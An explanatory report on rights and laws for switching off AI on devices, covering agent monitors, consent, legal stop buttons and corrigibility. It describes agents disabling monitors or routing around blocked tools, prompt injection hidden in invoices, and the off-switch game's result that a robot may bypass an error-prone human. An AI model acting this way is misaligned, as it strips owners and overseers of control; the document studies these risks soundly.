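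An AI component that monitors other agents is the hardest case, because it is both an AI and a security tool. In a hypothetical example, a small firm's agent makes 200 payments a day to suppliers, and one in a thousand is wrong. The monitor, a separate AI model, checks each payment before it goes out. It blocks 90% of the wrong payments, but also 2% of the correct ones.

| Agent | Monitor | Wrong payments sent in 30 days | Good payments blocked per day |
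|---|---|---:|---:|
| On | On | 0.6 | about 4 |
| On | Off | 6 | 0 |
| Off | On | 0 | 0 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

Turning off the agent removes the hazard, but someone then has to make the payments by hand. Turning off only the monitor lets through ten times as many wrong payments. The firm will still be tempted to do it, because about four suppliers a day complain that the monitor has made their money late, while it stops a wrong payment only about once every five or six days.

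The payment agent might turn the monitor off too, since it acts with its user's authority. Like the coding agent that got around its own file tool, it could treat the monitor as an obstacle to finishing its work. Or an attacker could hijack the agent and have it disable the monitor before stealing money. The integrity argument is strongest here. No agent should be able to turn the monitor off, even one that has permission to do everything else its user can do.

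But the owner still needs a way to turn the monitor off, because monitors fail too, as Falcon did in 2024. An AI monitor could block every payment after a bad update, or an attacker could trick it with text hidden in an invoice. The monitor also has to read everything the agents do, so it may see more of the firm's business than any single agent does.

One solution is to link the monitor's off switch to the agents'. The owner can turn off the monitor at any time, but doing so stops all the agents it watches before the monitor itself shuts down. The agents can't start again until the monitor is back on or a person has agreed to approve each action herself. This keeps the owner in full control and prevents anyone from leaving an agent running unwatched by accident.

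A user may want to run an agent without monitoring. If the agent sorts holiday photos on the user's own laptop and there is a backup, a clear warning is probably enough. If it spends a company's money or handles patients' records, the company has good reason to prevent its employees from doing this.

The drawback of connecting the switches is that a monitor crash would stop every agent that depends on it. An agent stopped halfway through paying salaries would leave some employees unpaid until someone noticed. The firm would need to decide beforehand which jobs an agent may finish without the monitor, and who takes over the others.

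The case for keeping an agent monitor on also holds only while there are agents to monitor. Once a home user has disabled every agent on her laptop, she should be able to disable the monitor too. She should also be able to disable an assistant that a vendor has bundled with the monitor and labelled as a security feature. The vendor may have a good case for guarding the monitor's switch while agents are running, but it should give the assistant a separate switch.

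## Do people have a right to switch off AI on devices they own?

If an adult buys a laptop and only she uses it, it is hard to justify stopping her from switching off the AI on it. The answer is less obvious when the owner and the user are different people, or when switching off a component affects someone else. It also depends on what she wants to do. A *right to refuse installation* would let her keep a component off the device, a *right to stop an action* would let her halt an agent mid-task, and a *right to remove* would let her delete a component permanently. These are moral claims, and the law recognises only some of them.

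Writers defend a right to switch off AI by appealing to ownership, to consent and privacy, to responsibility for what an agent does, or to the pressure vendors face when customers can refuse. All four arguments support letting someone switch off AI on her own laptop, but they lead to different conclusions when the user is an employee, a child or someone who can't work without the assistant.

### Ownership

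In 2017, EFF pointed out that Intel's Management Engine included a module for locating and wiping stolen laptops. Some people would be glad to have it, but EFF argued that "it should be up to hardware owners to decide" whether such code was on their computers. On this view, owners can remove a component without showing that it is dangerous or giving any other reason.

The free software movement, which Richard Stallman founded in the 1980s, goes further and holds that users should be free to run a program as they wish, study its source code, change it and share the result. Someone with those freedoms doesn't need the vendor to provide an off switch, because she can delete the assistant from the source code herself or use a version from someone who has.

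A software licence is a poor basis for insisting that a program run on a customer's processor and take up space on her disk. Vendors can reply that she owns the laptop but only licenses the software, and the licence does limit what she may do with the program. For example, it can stop her from selling copies. But a publisher also keeps the copyright in a novel, and that doesn't let it make a buyer keep the book.

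Ownership most clearly forbids vendors from interfering, such as by reinstalling an assistant that the owner has deleted. Whether vendors must also help owners remove it is a harder question, because a working uninstaller takes engineering, and owning a laptop doesn't normally entitle anyone to someone else's labour. EFF had a good argument that Intel should help, because Intel had locked everyone else's code out of its Management Engine and so only Intel could provide a supported way to disable it. The same argument applies to any vendor that blocks owners from changing a component themselves.

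An employee who objects to an assistant on her work laptop cannot appeal to ownership, because the laptop belongs to her employer. Any complaint she has must rest on her privacy or her terms of employment.

Ownership can also give the wrong person control. Suppose a man who can't use his hands writes and makes calls through a voice-controlled AI assistant on his care home's computer. If only ownership counts, the home may switch the assistant off without warning, leaving him unable to write or make calls. He needs protection against other people switching it off. The home could reasonably replace the assistant, but it should warn him first and keep the old one running until the new one works for him. Even if he bought his own computer, a relative who held the administrator account could still switch the assistant off.

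### Consent and privacy

*How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (2024) argues that a person who agreed to use a messaging app has not agreed to an AI assistant added to it two years later. It concludes that such features should be opt-in, so that people who do nothing keep the privacy they already had. People can also consent to one use of AI but not another. EFF's *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) notes that even people who find an AI feature useful may not want the vendor to train models on their work.

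Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, has applied the consent argument to operating systems. Signal uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. An agent on one of those devices can read the message before the app encrypts it or after the app decrypts it, without breaking the encryption. In 404 Media's *Signal's President Meredith Whittaker on Backdoors and AI*, she said that Microsoft's Recall, which saved screenshots of Signal messages along with everything else, violated the "contract between Signal and the person using it". The Next Web's *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* describes an essay for The Economist in which she accused operating system vendors of "hollowing out" Signal's ability to guarantee privacy.

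Whittaker has also warned that an agent working across many apps would need "something that looks like root permission", meaning nearly unrestricted control of the system (Tech Edition's *Signal president warns AI agents pose serious privacy and security risks*). Such an agent would probably send private data to the vendor's servers for processing.

Operating systems could always read what was on the screen, so Signal's users were already trusting Microsoft or Apple. Built-in agents make that trust riskier because they collect the messages, act on them, and may pass them to a remote server. The objection doesn't cover AI components with narrower access, such as a translation model that sees only the text a person pastes into it.

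An off switch also protects only one end of a conversation. If Ana disables Recall and her friend Ben leaves it on, Recall still saves snapshots of Ana's messages on Ben's laptop, and she has no right to change his settings. A default of "off" protects her better than her own switch does, because most of the people she writes to will probably never change it. Microsoft adopted that default for Recall after a public backlash.

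On a shared family computer, one parent's agreement doesn't cover the other parent or the children. Requiring everyone's consent would let one person veto an assistant that four others want. Separate settings for each account, like Recall's, avoid most of the conflict. But if the whole family uses the same folder, an agent can read everyone's files there as soon as one person gives it access, so private files would have to be kept elsewhere.

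Young children can't give informed consent, so a parent has to decide for them and may remove a chatbot the child wants to keep. The parent's authority weakens as the child grows up. A sixteen-year-old has a fair claim to turn off an assistant that summarises her messages, though her parents may still insist on a filter that blocks strangers.

### Responsibility

If an AI agent orders 400 printer cartridges on a user's card, the shop will expect her to pay, and her bank may well treat the order as her own. It would be unfair to hold her to it if she saw the order going through and could not stop it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The Responsibility Gap* that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a machine whose behaviour they can neither predict nor control.

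Responsibility is harder to assign when AI agents delegate work. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit et al., 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to book a trip. That agent hires an AI travel agent, which contacts a hotel's agent. The user may know only the first agent, and the others may not know who she is. The paper concludes that people must keep the right to supervise and control their agents. In this example, a stop command would have to reach the hotel's agent too, or the booking might still go ahead.

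Employees who don't own the devices they use can still have a right to stop an AI if they are responsible for what it does. For example, if a firm's agent pays suppliers under a bookkeeper's login, she may have to explain each payment, so she should be able to stop the agent even though the firm owns the laptop, the agent and the money. She doesn't need to remove it, because once she has stopped it and told her manager, the firm can decide what to do next.

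Vendors could misuse this argument by adding a stop button and then blaming the user for not pressing it. For example, a stop button would have given PocketOS no real control over the loss of its database. A vendor should be able to pass responsibility to the user only for actions she had a realistic chance to stop.

An infected computer is a harder case because the owner's choices can harm strangers. If she turns off her antivirus and criminals use her laptop to attack a hospital, the hospital can reasonably blame her for part of the damage. That responsibility gives her a reason to leave the antivirus on or disconnect the laptop. Vendors make a similar argument about protecting other people, but this reasoning doesn't favour keeping agents on. If someone hijacks her email agent and uses it to defraud her contacts, she has a duty to stop it as soon as she finds out.

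### The threat of refusal

A vendor has to work harder on a component when customers can refuse it. An off switch can therefore benefit people who never turn the AI off, including those who like it. After becoming chief executive of Mozilla, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo faced a backlash when he talked about bringing AI into Firefox. One of his first decisions was to build an off switch for the browser's AI. In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* (2026), he writes that users taught him that "having a way out" matters most.

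Some critics doubt that vendors are responding to customers at all. In the AI Now Institute's *Big Tech is spending trillions on AI*, Brennan attributes the "deliberate push for AI everywhere" to the huge sums that AI companies have invested. If that is right, customers can't rely on vendors to hold back an assistant that few people want, so they need a way to refuse it.

Customers can threaten to leave. One respondent in Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* had switched search engine and email provider to avoid mandatory AI. *The next premium feature in tech might be the absence of AI* (Singh, 2026) reports that Google suggested the rival search engine DuckDuckGo to a user who wanted to search without AI.

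Leaving an office suite or a messaging app is much harder. Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025), in *Imposing AI*, point out that people stay with a product because they can't take their files with them in a usable format, or because their colleagues won't switch. Their example is Microsoft 365, for which Microsoft announced price increases in January 2025 of 43% for personal subscriptions and 30% for family ones. An off switch is most useful here, since it lets people refuse the AI and keep the product. The vendor can also learn from its use which feature people dislike, which it may not learn from a cancelled subscription.

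The threat of taking business elsewhere weakens when the user isn't the customer. If a company buys 5,000 office licences, the vendor has to please whoever signs the contract. Employees who dislike the assistant can complain, but they can't switch vendors themselves.

### Which rights do the arguments support?

| Argument | Refuse installation | Stop an action | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Strong, for the owner | Strong, for the owner | Strong, for the owner |
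| Consent and privacy | Strong, if the component handles personal data | Strong, because people can withdraw consent | Moderate |
| Responsibility | Weak | Strong, for whoever answers for the agent | Weak |
| Pressure on vendors | Strong | Weak | Moderate |

Of the three rights, the right to stop an action has the broadest support, because it alone clearly extends to people who don't own the device. A workable rule is that anyone whose name, money or private data an agent is using should be able to stop that use. This rule covers the bookkeeper, but it doesn't let the care home interrupt the disabled man's email, since the assistant is writing in his name.

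The case for a right to refuse installation depends more on the kind of component. A person has good reason to expect a vendor to ask before it adds an agent that reads her messages, but much less reason to expect this for a model that sharpens photos. Owning the device would support her claim to be asked in both cases, but a vendor that asked about every model would soon train people to click "yes" without reading.

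The case for a right to delete an AI component, rather than just disable it, rests mostly on ownership. A fully disabled component can't read anyone's data or act in anyone's name, so disabling it already addresses most of the concerns about privacy and responsibility. Deleting it frees disk space and makes it harder for an intruder or a faulty update to restart it. These are good reasons for an owner to delete it, but they don't entitle an employee to delete her employer's software.

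Many vendors evidently let people turn off an AI feature without letting them fully remove an agent. In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues read the documentation of 30 AI products from 18 companies and recorded which controls each product offered. They found a way to turn an AI feature on or off in 18 of 22 products, a way to stop proactive suggestions and background AI in 8 of 24, and a way to revoke an agent's access and clear its working state in 11 of 28. Each count excludes products to which the control didn't apply. The team didn't test whether the controls worked, and it looked only at what was visible from the United States.

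### How many people switch AI off?

In the months after Firefox added its AI controls, about 1% of users turned off all AI and another 3% or so turned off particular features, according to Enzor-DeMeo. People mostly kept translation and were more likely to turn off features closer to generative AI.

Surveys suggest that many people would like to avoid built-in AI. The market-research firm Circana found that 35% of US adults were not interested in having AI in their devices, and 59% of those cited privacy as a reason (Chain Drug Review's *Consumers recognize AI in devices but resistance remains*). In a YouGov survey for ZDNET and Aberdeen Research, 31% of US adults said they would stop using a product if they couldn't turn off its AI assistant (EMARKETER's *AI assistants face consumer skepticism, value concerns*). Another 38% said they might, according to Jikguard's *Only 8% of Americans would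 pay extra for AI*.

In a June 2026 Deltapoll survey of 2,055 adults in Britain, 42% said they deliberately limited how much AI they used, and 70% thought avoiding it would be difficult or impossible (King's College London, *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, 2026).

Part of the gap between 1% and a third exists because people can tell a pollster they would abandon a product without having to do it. Firefox's AI features may also bother people less than an agent would, and defaults probably matter too. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% chose to donate. When the default was to donate, 82% stayed donors, and when people had to choose with no default, 79% chose to donate. People could change either default with almost no effort, yet the "no" default roughly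 halved the share who were donors.

The 1% figure therefore doesn't show that the other 99% want AI in their browser. Mozilla could find out by turning AI on by default for some new users and off for others, and by requiring a third group to choose before browsing.

*Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) found a similar pattern among websites, whose owners can ask AI companies not to train on their pages. These opt-outs were rare among the sites studied in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. Among the Czech and Slovak sites, most opt-outs came from a dominant web platform that had set them by default. Website owners aren't device users, but the result is another reason not to assume that a default setting reflects someone's choice.

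### Why a right on paper may not be usable

Someone who decides to turn AI off may have trouble finding the setting. In November 2026, an iPhone owner told Schulz (2026) that an automatic overnight update had added AI tools she didn't want. Schulz's guide, *How to wipe AI from your life*, directs people like her to the content restrictions under Screen Time, which many adults associate with controlling children's phones. They would have to follow different steps on a Windows laptop or an Android tablet.

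Many settings also have unclear defaults. Kochar and colleagues found that only 40% of the controls in their audit had a documented default, so a user may not know whether she has to turn something off or whether it was never on.

A vendor can technically let people refuse an AI feature and still wear them down. Beignon and colleagues spent four months collecting 90 screenshots of new AI features in 53 apps and websites. Adobe Photoshop opened with a pop-up about generative AI, and after the user closed it, a second message promoted the same feature. Other apps offered "maybe later" where a user might have wanted to say "no", and turning off AI training on X took five steps. The researchers chose mostly apps they used themselves and looked for cases of this kind, so the collection doesn't measure how common the practice is.

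Asking for consent more often could make this worse. Kochar and colleagues warn that people might dismiss a long list of agent controls without reading it, as they do with cookie banners. A better design would turn sensitive components off by default and, like Firefox, offer one general setting alongside the separate ones.

The strongest deterrent to switching off AI may be the loss of an unrelated feature. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of complaints on social media, quotes a person who said she could keep an email feature only by giving the provider access to all her emails for training language models. One post doesn't prove that the provider set that condition, but people who believe it did will give up either their privacy or the feature. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* recommends that services state which features still work after someone opts out. Without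 that information, people can find out what they will lose only by turning the AI off and seeing what stops working.

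## What does the law require?

The law gives people only partial rights to refuse, stop and remove AI, and often gives those rights to someone other than the device's owner. In the EU, a user can uninstall many apps that came with her phone. From December 2027, an employer's staff must also be able to stop an AI system that ranks job applicants. These rules come from separate laws, and neither necessarily covers an AI agent built into an operating system.

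Few laws deal with stopping AI. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements for stopping it.

| Rule | Who must act or provide the control | Who may use it | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Markets Act, Article 6(3) | The largest platform companies | Users | Apps on the companies' operating systems | Since March 2024 |
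| EU ePrivacy Directive, Article 5(3) | Anyone who stores or reads data on a device | Users | Consent before storing or reading | Already, through national laws |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | Users | Automatic security updates, stored data | From December 11, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Providers of high-risk AI | Assigned overseers | The running system | From December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
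| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Organisations using high-risk AI | The same organisations | Their own use of it | Same dates |
| Korea's emergency shutdown | Developers, providers and users, on request | Heads of government agencies | AI that threatens life or body | Enacted in 2020 |
| China's exit rule | Providers of human-like AI services | Users | The user's own session | Since July 15, 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Developers of the largest models | The developer | Training, the model and modified versions | Never (vetoed in 2024) |
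| US AI Kill Switch Act | The largest developers | The developer, or Homeland Security by order | Running models | Not enacted |

### Uninstalling an app

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates "gatekeepers", companies so large that other businesses depend on them to reach customers. A gatekeeper must let people easily uninstall any app on its operating system. The first operating systems the EU listed were Google's Android, Apple's iOS and Microsoft's Windows. Users don't have to give a reason, and nobody has to prove harm to competition, whereas the US government had to prove it in its case against Microsoft.

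A gatekeeper may refuse only if the operating system or device needs the app to work and it is technically impossible for other companies to offer the app as a separate product. A phone's settings menu probably meets both conditions. An AI chat app meets neither, because the phone works without it and other companies offer competing apps.

AI built more deeply into the system is harder to classify. The DMA defines a software application as a digital product or service that runs on an operating system. Microsoft could argue that the AI agent in the Settings app is part of Windows, so there is no application to uninstall. Microsoft could hardly call the agent essential, because Windows works without it, but it may still not be an application.

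The right is also limited to removal, so this article doesn't guarantee that uninstalling an agent will stop a task running on the vendor's servers or revoke the agent's login tokens.

### Downloads, updates and leftover data

The ePrivacy Directive, best known for cookie banners, gives people a limited right to refuse installation. A company needs a person's informed consent to store information on her device, with narrow exceptions. The main exception is for storage that is strictly necessary for an online service she has explicitly requested.

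Critics have invoked this rule against silent downloads of AI models, such as the 4-gigabyte file that Chrome placed on people's computers. In *Planet49*, a 2019 case about cookies, the EU's highest court held that the rule applies even if the stored information isn't personal data, so it doesn't help Google that the file contains a general-purpose model and none of the user's own information. Google's better defence is that the file belongs to a browser the user chose to install. That might work for the scam detector, which protects her while she browses, but it is weaker for a writing assistant she never asked for.

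The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products that contain software, from routers to operating systems. Manufacturers will normally have to turn on automatic security updates where these suit the product, but they must give users a clear and easy way to opt out and an option to postpone. Where technically feasible, they must also deliver security updates separately from updates that change what the product does. Someone who blocks updates to keep a removed assistant from coming back could then install only the security fixes, if the manufacturer lets her decline the new features. The Act does not expressly require manufacturers to allow this.

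Users must also be able to remove all their data and settings permanently, securely and easily. For Porter, the imaginary laptop assistant, that should cover its index and its notes about the owner, but not the program itself.

### Who may press the AI Act's stop button?

The EU's AI Act requires a stop button only for high-risk AI systems. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. AI in products such as medical devices and machinery can also be high-risk.

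The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must build in a way to stop it. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt in a *safe state*. The Act doesn't define the term, but engineers generally mean a condition in which the system can remain without causing further harm.

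Suppose a supermarket chain uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants. The software company must supply a stop button, and the chain must assign people, perhaps two personnel managers, to oversee the system. Those managers may stop it, but applicants and shop assistants may not. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision and complain to the authorities. A shop assistant who notices that the system rejects everyone over fifty can tell a manager.

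Consumers have even less claim to a stop button, and Article 14 gives them no right to one. The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a *deployer*, and the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* excludes anyone using AI "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". Someone who uses a laptop's assistant for personal tasks at home is therefore not a deployer. An assistant that summarises emails and fills in forms is also unlikely to be high-risk.

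Deployers have the means to stop using a high-risk system and, in some cases, a duty to do so. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must suspend its use of the system if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, and must inform the provider or distributor and the relevant authority. The supermarket suspends only its own use, so the same software can keep ranking applicants for other companies. Perez also points out that the provider writes the instructions, and that the Act gives the deployer no independent way to discover the risks that remain when staff follow them.

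As of December 2026, neither duty applies yet, so the AI Act does not oblige anyone to build a stop button. The rules for stand-alone systems, such as the one that ranks applicants, were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to December 2, 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products start on August 2, 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

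### Korea, Vietnam and China

South Korea has had a law on the emergency shutdown of AI since 2020. The head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to shut down a system if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Whoever receives the request must comply unless they have good cause to refuse.

The weakness is that nobody has to build the shutdown beforehand; the science minister may only recommend that companies do so. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how an emergency shutdown might work, which suggests that the government doesn't regard the problem as solved. Perez doubts the power would be much use in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no institution exists to exercise it. The law doesn't entitle users to an off switch, even though it may require them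 to switch off AI when an agency asks.

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility for serious incidents more clearly. Developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system, and a government agency can require suspension or recall if necessary. Users must record and report the incident and cooperate with the repair.

Since July 2026, China has required providers of human-like AI services, such as AI companions, to end the service promptly when a user asks to exit. Twelve American states have passed a total of thirteen laws on companion chatbots. None of these laws requires the operator to end a conversation, but three forbid the chatbot from discouraging a user who wants to take a break.

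China's rule lets a user end a conversation, which is much less than disabling the software. The rule applies to services that interact like a person, so it may not cover an agent that moves files or pays bills in the background.

### Two American bills

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model itself and every modified version under the developer's control. Developers would not have had to shut down copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves. They would also have had to say in advance when they would order a shutdown, and to consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure.

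The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, would give the government the power to order a shutdown. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the bill came days after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident involving its own models. Developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down.

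The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after a serious incident, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports penalties of up to $20 million per violation. A developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The bill would not give ordinary users a kill switch.

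The bill went to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and had not become law by early October. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless Congress enacts it first. No American AI law now gives the government such a power. When the government caused Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, it relied on export controls.

### Four questions for a law on stopping

Having a button does not ensure that anyone will press it. Perez recounts what happened in February 2026 at a subway station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Anyone present had the authority to stop that escalator, and the danger was plain to see. With AI, the danger is often hidden and people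 may disagree about who is in charge, so Perez argues that a law on stopping has to answer four questions:

1. What can people stop, at what point, how quickly, and with what side effects? (Perez calls these technical affordances.)
2. Who may stop it, and over whose objection? (Interruption authority.)
3. What evidence is enough to justify a stop? (Epistemic triggers.)
4. Whose knowledge counts when people disagree about that evidence? (Epistemic standing.)

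The AI Act requires a way to halt a high-risk system and lets assigned overseers decide when to use it. It does not specify what evidence they need to do so or who may restart the system afterwards.

The first question is especially difficult for AI agents, because an agent runs in several places at once. Perez lists six points where someone could intervene: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different companies often control these, and stopping one can leave the others running. If a company blocks an agent's access to one tool, the agent may try another, as Gemini CLI did. None of the forty instruments provides for halting an agent at several points at once, and none in force covers the agent's server, the processors or the power supply.

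The seven instruments with binding requirements are the EU AI Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. The criteria for inclusion are broad. California's law, for example, qualifies because it requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has altered an AI system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. Only the EU AI Act, Korea's 2020 law and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a system while it is running. The EU's provision is the only one of the three that doesn't apply until December 2027.

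Perez left out measures that affect a single user and leave the system running for everyone else, which is why the count omits China's exit rule. The survey also covers only instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, so it excludes general software laws. The count of seven is therefore good evidence that governments have done little to make AI systems stoppable for everyone, but it doesn't measure how many laws let a person switch off the AI on her own laptop.

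### What stopped 1,213 harmful systems?

Perez also studied what happens in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately read reports on 1,400 incidents and record whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and, if nothing did, whether something could have. Perez set the rules for resolving disagreements before applying them, and decided some of the hardest cases personally. AI was incidental in 187 incidents, which left 1,213.

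In 972 of these cases, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, an institution usually stopped it. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off access in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system, the closest equivalent to a kill switch, stopped it in only 32.

The study defines "no stop" strictly. In 2016, a security robot at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley ran into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but this still counts as no stop because the harm was already over.

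In 340 of the 972 cases, someone could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but something it required was missing. In some of these cases, the means existed but nobody had the legal authority to require their use. For example, courts went on using COMPAS, a program that scored defendants on their risk of reoffending, after critics had documented its errors and racial bias. In others, the system lacked the necessary technology. A mall robot, for instance, had no system that could detect a child in time.

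| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Incidents involving systems that act on their own resembled the physical cases, with technology missing in 30 and legal authority in 5. But 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so we can infer little about agents on a computer, which an operating system can at least terminate.

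A user-controlled off switch would not have prevented all the physical harm. Chatbots were involved in 18 of the 51 cases of physical harm where the technology to stop it was lacking, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice. In such cases, the person in danger would have had to use the switch themselves.

The finding that the gap is usually in legal authority depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told both models to treat deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap, reasoning that the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. Someone else could reasonably call many of these cases technical, because platforms can't reliably detect such content before it spreads. Both models cited the rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 counted as technical, the legal share would fall from 80% to about 41%. The low legal share for physical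 harm depends much less on this rule, since few deepfakes fall into that group.

The models' answers also differed fairly often. Before Perez resolved the differences, their answers matched in 80% of the incidents on what stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Typically, a company could have turned off its own system but had no legal duty to, and one model might code a stop as available while the other coded the authority to require it as missing. Matching answers were not necessarily correct either. Perez rechecked 24 incidents with matching answers, chosen mainly because they were difficult, and changed the answer in five.

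The 80% figure for incidents without a stop is more reliable, since it was 83% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically. But it covers only incidents in which something went wrong. If someone stops an agent before it does any damage, a journalist is unlikely to write about it and the database is unlikely to include it. We therefore can't learn from the study how often people try to stop AI systems and succeed.

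### Between uninstalling and halting

A home user's AI agent can easily fall outside both the laws on uninstalling and the laws on halting. The DMA lets users remove apps, but it does not cover what an agent is doing at the moment. The AI Act covers running systems only in high-risk uses, and it gives the power to stop them to an organisation's overseers. Emergency powers belong to officials and are meant for much greater dangers than an agent making a few wrong payments.

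Suppose Porter starts paying the wrong bills. If it is part of the operating system, its vendor may argue that it isn't an app the owner can uninstall. She isn't a deployer, because she uses it at home, and no government agency will order a shutdown over one household's bills. EU data-protection law lets her withdraw any consent she gave for the use of her personal data, but a vendor can sometimes rely on other legal grounds, such as needing the data to provide a service she signed up for. To stop the next payment, she depends mostly on her bank or on whatever off switch the vendor chose to include.

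Rules on halting a system can reasonably be stricter than rules on uninstalling an app. If a hospital stops the software that ranks patients by urgency, other people may suffer, so the law has to settle who can stop it and on what evidence. When a woman stops the agent that pays her own bills, most of the consequences fall on her. Perez's second, third and fourth questions are then easy to answer: she may stop it, she needs no evidence, and her own judgement is enough. That leaves the technical question of how to stop the agent partway through a job without causing new problems.

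Perez proposes, among other remedies, a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use without a password or technical knowledge. It would be required only where an agent operates physical equipment, so the requirement would cover an agent that runs an oven but not one that runs a bank account.

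## How does switching off a component compare with shutting down a deployed AI?

AI safety researchers worry that some AI systems might try to stop people from shutting them down. They call a system *corrigible* if it accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it, and they have spent more than a decade trying to work out how to build one. Their problem overlaps with that of a laptop owner who wants to switch off an AI component, but a switch that works well for her may do little against a system that resists shutdown.

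The mathematician Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people might control machines by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Some people have argued that an AI would resist this only if it were programmed to preserve itself, while others think almost any goal could lead to resistance. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes co-author Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot that rates its options by how much coffee they deliver will give a low rating to any option that gets it switched off on the way to the kitchen.

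### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this dispute as a game between a human and a robot. The robot moves first. It can act immediately and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch. It can also switch itself off, or it can *defer*, which means announcing its plan and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to produce as much value as possible for the human, but it is unsure of U, the value its action would have for her. Switching off is worth zero.

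Suppose Porter, the imaginary laptop assistant, could move its owner to a cheaper insurance policy. There is a 90% chance that the new policy suits her, which is worth +10, and a 10% chance that it excludes something she needs, which is worth −20. Porter can't tell which is true, but she can. The three options are worth:

- acting: E[U] = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring: E[max(U, 0)] = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

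E is the expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Deferring is worth 2 more than acting because the owner blocks the bad policy, which avoids a loss of 20 one time in ten. Porter therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working, even though it is fairly confident its plan is good.

The paper proves that, in general, if the human always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the robot's other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The same mathematics explains why free information is worth having, since a person who presses the switch gives the robot information about whether the action was a good idea.

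A random shutdown gives no information about the policy. If lightning had a 50% chance of cutting the power however good or bad the policy was, waiting would be worth half of 7, or 3.5, and Porter would do better to act at once. The robot's best choice therefore depends on whether it treats a shutdown as a judgement about its plan or as bad luck.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the policy is good or bad. Deferring is worth 0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20, which simplifies to 9 − 11e. Acting is worth 7, so deferring is better only if e is below 2/11, or about 18%. Above that rate, a robot that cares only about the owner's interests has a reason to bypass her.

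A more confident robot tolerates fewer human mistakes. If the chance of a bad policy is only 1%, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the human's error rate, so deferring is better only if e is below about 2%.

| Owner's error rate | Deferring, if 10% of policies are bad (acting is worth 7) | Deferring, if 1% are bad (acting is worth 9.7) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 9.0 | 9.9 |
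| 1% | 8.9 | 9.8 |
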